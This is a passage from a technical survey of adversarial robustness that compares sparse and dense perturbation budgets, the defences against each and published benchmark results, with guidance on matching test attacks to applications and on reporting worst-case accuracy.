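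FGSM's changes of 0.05 are closer to what a faulty sensor might produce, but they can also make the attack detectable by making the data inconsistent. The distance travelled should agree with the GPS position, and the time should never go backwards. Shifting all seven numbers independently may break several of these rules, while changing a single number can break only the rules that involve it.

The suitable measure therefore depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who has taken over one sensor can change one number by a lot, so the test should limit the number of altered sensors. An attacker who can rewrite the whole message, but has to pass a check on each reading, can change every number within that reading's tolerance, so the test needs a separate limit on the largest change to each number. The limit for the GPS position can't be used to set the limit for the charge, because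 a plausible error in one can't be inferred from a plausible error in the other.

Keeping the model secret would give limited protection here. The model has only seven inputs, so an attacker can estimate the gradient from 14 queries by moving each one slightly up and down. FGSM did almost as much damage with this estimate as with the true gradient. Attacks computed on a separately trained network were weaker, but still did more damage than random noise in most cases.

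### Matching the test to the application

The table matches each application to a measure and a type of attack, based on the changes that an attacker could make.

| Application | Permitted change | Suitable measure | Suitable test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | add, remove or disguise whole words, some at a higher cost to the message | weighted L1 size, or the number of words if all cost the same | sparse search over whole words |
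| Malware detector with yes-or-no features | add features that leave the program working | number of added features (L0 and L1 are equal) | greedy sparse attack that only adds features, followed by a check that the program still works |
| Card payments and loan applications | change some fields at a known or estimated price, and others not at all | total price (weighted L1 size), compared with the attacker's gain | search over valid records by gain in score per dollar |
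| Medical measurements, attacker can alter a few entries | large but medically possible changes, with linked fields kept consistent | number of altered fields | sparse attack with a valid range for each field |
| Medical measurements, small errors in many entries | changes within normal measurement error | each change divided by the field's usual error, with a peak limit | dense attack with a separate limit for each field |
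| Road signs and other objects | strong changes to a small connected area, in printable colours | share of the surface covered | attack confined to that area, tested from many distances and angles |
| Controller, attacker has taken over a few sensors | large changes to those readings | number of altered sensors | sparse attack, or the one-step L1 attack with a valid range |
| Controller, attacker can alter every reading but must pass checks | small changes to all readings | each change divided by that sensor's tolerance, with a peak limit | FGSM or PGD with a separate limit for each reading |

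## Testing and training a model against both kinds of change

A model that passes a test with dense attacks may still fail against sparse ones, and an attacker can choose either. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a digit classifier to resist dense attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.3. It classified 90.3% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 4.2% under attacks with an L1 budget of 10. A second classifier, trained against L1 attacks, classified 70.0% correctly under the L1 attacks and 0.0% under the dense ones.

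### Why a defence suits one kind of attack

In a linear model, the largest absolute weight limits the damage from a sparse (L1) attack, and the sum of the absolute weights limits the damage from a dense (L-infinity) attack. Defending against both attacks therefore requires keeping both quantities small.

Suppose an input has one strong feature with a value of 1 and four weak ones of 0.3 each, and the model makes an error once its score falls to zero. The table compares two sets of weights, ignoring the valid range.

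| Weights | Score before the attack | L1 size needed | Peak change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.44 |

When the model uses the weak features, an attacker needs more than twice the L1 size but less than half the peak change. Each weak feature adds only 0.3 to the score but adds 1 to the sum of the weights, and a larger sum lets an attacker who changes many features move the score further with the same peak change.

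Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used a result from robust optimisation to turn this into a training method. For a support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, training on the worst perturbations within a budget is equivalent under mild conditions to minimising

$$c\,\|w\| + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\big)$$

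The first term is a penalty on the weights, and the sum is the usual training loss, where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For L1 attacks, this is the largest absolute weight, and penalizing it tends to make all the weights equal in size. For L-infinity attacks, it is the sum of the absolute weights, and penalizing that sets many of them to zero.

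### Even weights against sparse attacks

Demontis and colleagues measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over $n$ features with

$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{n\,\|w\|_\infty}$$

Evenness is 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. The earlier five-feature model, with weights of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, has an evenness of $8/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$.

They then attacked classifiers trained with five different penalties. The spam filters used 200 yes-or-no word features, and the attacker could add or remove words. The detectors of malicious PDF files used counts of 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might break the file. As the attacker changed more features, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly in both applications.

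When the weights are spread evenly, none of them is zero, so the classifier has to process every feature, which is a drawback on phones and other small devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore tried a weighted mix of the two penalties. The resulting classifier had many more zero weights and was still reasonably secure.

Classifiers with more even weights were not always more secure. On the PDF files, the classifier with the mixed penalty had less even weights than a standard support vector machine but withstood the attack better. The evenness measure covers all the weights, while an attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the weights that make a file look legitimate.

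*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) reports a similar benefit for Android malware detection, where a penalty on the largest weight gave better security than earlier, less principled ways of evening out the weights. There is less experimental evidence for the opposite defence, which keeps the sum of the weights small to resist L-infinity attacks. Demontis and colleagues tested dense attacks on handwritten digits, but with an L2 budget, so their argument for this defence is mathematical.

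### A task in which the two defences conflict

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a task in which no classifier, linear or not, can do well against both kinds of attack. Each example has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

- One strong feature equals $y$ with a probability of at least one half, and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each of $d$ weak features follows a bell curve with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

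A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the weak features are informative together. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 2$, each has a mean of only 0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label. Their sum has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

The dense attack shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the other class, or 0.04 in this example. The sparse attack reverses the sign of the strong feature, which takes an L1 size of 2. The proof compares the inputs that result:

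1. Apply the dense attack to examples of class 1. Their strong feature still has the distribution of class 1, but their weak features now have that of class −1.
2. Apply the sparse attack to examples of class −1. Their strong feature now has the distribution of class 1, and their weak features still have that of class −1.
3. The two groups have identical distributions, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels are opposite. A classifier that answers 1 on a share $p$ of these inputs is right on a share $p$ of the first group and $1 - p$ of the second.
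4. The same argument applies with the classes swapped. Averaged over both classes, the accuracy under the dense attack and the accuracy under the sparse attack add up to exactly 100%.

A classifier that is 90% accurate under the dense attack is therefore only 10% accurate under the sparse one. A classifier that always answers 1 is 50% accurate under each attack, and no classifier has a higher average accuracy across the two.

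The conflict depends on the budgets. In the example, the dense attack has a total L1 size of 400, 200 times that of the sparse attack. An L1 change of 2 would barely affect a classifier that adds up the weak features, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature would withstand any peak change below 1. Tramèr and Boneh also found settings in which a classifier can resist both attacks, but only if it is nonlinear. They caution that real data are far more complex, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for images.

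### The measured trade-off on images

On real images, the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. They used SLIDE to train against L1 changes and tested with several attacks. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

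| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity attacks | L1 attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| On both attacks for each image | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| On the stronger attack for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no trade-off, a single network could match both specialised ones and reach a worst-case accuracy of 66.2%. The best network fell 5 points short. L1 training gave considerable protection against L-infinity attacks, but L-infinity training gave little against L1 attacks.

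The results were worse on digits, with budgets of 0.3 for L-infinity, 2 for L2 and 10 for L1. Separate networks reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% against the attacks they had trained on, but the best joint network had a worst-case accuracy of 52.4%. Like those of the digit network described earlier, its gradients were a poor guide for attacks. Its accuracy was 75.7% under a standard L2 gradient attack but 59.7% under an L2 attack that uses no gradients.

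An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change, for example by using half of each budget. Against a linear model, this never does better than the stronger of the two full attacks, because its effect is a weighted average of theirs. On the best joint CIFAR-10 network, combined attacks lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, so testing the two kinds separately slightly overstated its robustness.

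### Training against three norms at once

When a training program runs a separate attack for each norm and keeps the strongest result, each attack searches only within its own budget. Maini and colleagues developed multi steepest descent, which combines the norms in one attack. At every step, it computes a candidate for each norm, projects it onto that norm's budget, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. A single attack can therefore begin by changing many pixels slightly and later change a few pixels a lot.

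The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1.

| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Against L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Against L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| On the strongest attack for each image | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
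| On all three attacks for each image | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Multi steepest descent also did best on digits, with a worst-case accuracy of 58.4%. Training on the strongest attack came second at 42.1%, ahead of training on all three attacks, which came second on CIFAR-10.

The network trained against L1 attacks did surprisingly badly, even against L1 attacks. It resisted the gradient attack used in training fairly well but failed against attacks that use no gradients. Tramèr and Boneh had a similar problem when SLIDE always updated the same share of the features during training. They solved it by choosing that share at random for each attack, which may be one reason their L1-trained network did much better.

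The L1 figures in both tables may be too high, because the tests predate L1-APGD, which found perturbations that older attacks missed. Training against several norms takes a lot of computation. Croce and Hein, in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), reduced it by starting with a network that already resists attacks in one norm and fine-tuning it briefly for the others.

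### Results from 2026

Two studies report further gains. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that reduces correlations between a network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) builds a network with four versions of its most sensitive layers, chosen for their accuracy on unaltered images and under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. A small component called a router picks one version for each input. Both papers report results against AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks.

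| Method and images | Budgets (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2O, CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| S2O, CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |
| CurveMoE, CIFAR-100 | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 58.3% | 19.7% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 18.2% |
| CurveMoE, 100 ImageNet classes | 4/255, 2, 75 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 54.3% | 67.6% | 39.7% |

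The gains were small. Jin and colleagues' penalty raised worst-case accuracy by 0.8 and 0.4 points compared with the same training without it. Zhang and Wang's network scored 2.4 and 2.1 points higher than the best alternative they tested.

A router gives attackers a new target. Zhang and Wang designed an L-infinity attack that steers an image to the layers specialised for L1 attacks and makes those layers misclassify it. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.6% under this attack, compared with 19.7% under the standard L-infinity test. The 14.6% is also below the reported worst-case accuracy of 18.2%, which did not include the new attack.

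Accuracy on the standard tests could even rise as a network became more vulnerable to a different attack. When Zhang and Wang allowed more specialised layers into the ImageNet network, its accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.5% under the standard L-infinity test but fell from 38.2% to 15.7% under the attack on the router.

### Attacks that were not part of the training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, examined how training against one attack carries over to others. They trained 48 networks against eight kinds of attack, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and tested each network at six sizes of every attack. A network's score against an attack is its total accuracy over the six sizes, divided by the total for the best network trained against that attack at each size, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as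 the specialised ones.

The table gives scores for four networks. The last column is the average over L1 attacks and five attacks that distort images in other ways, such as by adding fog or snow.

| Training | L-infinity score | L2 score | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Against L-infinity, up to 8/255 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| Against L-infinity, up to 32/255 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
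| Against L2, up to 9.4 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training against larger L-infinity changes improved the L-infinity score but lowered the other scores, so a tester who ran only L-infinity attacks would have judged the third network better than the second. Training against L2 attacks transferred best to other kinds of attack.

Kang and colleagues trained a network with an L1 budget of 1,200, and it scored 87 against L1 attacks and 59 against L-infinity attacks. Adding L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255 to the training lowered these scores to 62 and 44. Tramèr and Boneh had found that joint training improved worst-case accuracy, but on smaller images and with much smaller budgets. Kang and colleagues' L1 scores may be too high because they used a Frank-Wolfe attack with shrinking steps, a kind that Tramèr and Boneh found weak.

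### How budgets decide which attack looks worse

For a linear model, the two kinds of attack do equal damage when

$$B \max_i |w_i| = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If $B$ is larger than this, the sparse attack looks more dangerous, and if $\epsilon$ is larger, the dense one does. On the earlier hypothetical CIFAR-10 classifier with normally distributed weights, an L1 attack with a budget of 12 does as much damage as an evenly spread perturbation with a total of about 44. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a total of 96, so the dense attack does about twice as much damage as the sparse one. At 2/255, the total is 24, and the sparse attack does almost twice as much damage.

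Jin and colleagues' results show the same reversal. With the L1 budget fixed at 12, accuracy was lower under L1 attacks than under L-infinity attacks when the L-infinity budget was 2/255, but higher when it was 8/255. The two comparisons used networks trained for different budgets, but someone who saw only one comparison could wrongly conclude that one kind of change is more dangerous in general.

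The smaller set of budgets also makes the L-infinity test, one of the three, redundant. Changing all 3,072 features by 2/255, the most that the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L2 size of about 0.43, which is within the L2 budget of 0.5. Any image that withstands every allowed L2 perturbation therefore withstands every allowed L-infinity one.

Zhang and Wang's ImageNet network looks far more robust to L1 attacks (67.6%) than to L-infinity attacks (42.0%), but at the usual image size their L-infinity budget allows about 31 times as much total change as their L1 budget. Their L1 budget of 75 is also less than a third of the 255 that Croce and Hein used on ImageNet.

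### How to report the results

Testing each attack at a single budget hides these effects, so a report should show accuracy over a range of budgets for each kind of change. Maini and colleagues plot accuracy against budget for all three norms. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the range so that the smallest budget barely affects a network trained against the attack, and the largest either cuts that network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. In one of their tests, a network trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist warped images, but only because the warping was slight.

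Separate accuracy curves for sparse and dense attacks don't give the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of images that withstand both, because different images may fail under each attack. If accuracy is 60% under sparse attacks and 60% under dense ones, the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To calculate it, the tester has to record the results image by image.

Attacks that search for the smallest change make this easier. Suppose they find the following sizes for three images:

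| Image | Smallest L1 size found | Smallest peak change found |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05 |
| B | 15 | 0.02 |
| C | 20 | 0.04 |

With an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the sparse attack fools the model on A and the dense attack fools it on B. Accuracy is 67% under each attack but 33% in the worst case. The same list gives the worst case for any other pair of budgets without running the attacks again, so a tester can publish a grid of worst-case accuracies with L1 budgets along one side and L-infinity budgets along the other.

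Papers also differ in how they define their combined figure. Most use "union accuracy" for the worst case, but *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of accuracy under L-infinity and L2 attacks. A model with 80% accuracy under one attack and 20% under the other would score 50% by that definition, but at most 20% against an attacker who can choose between them.
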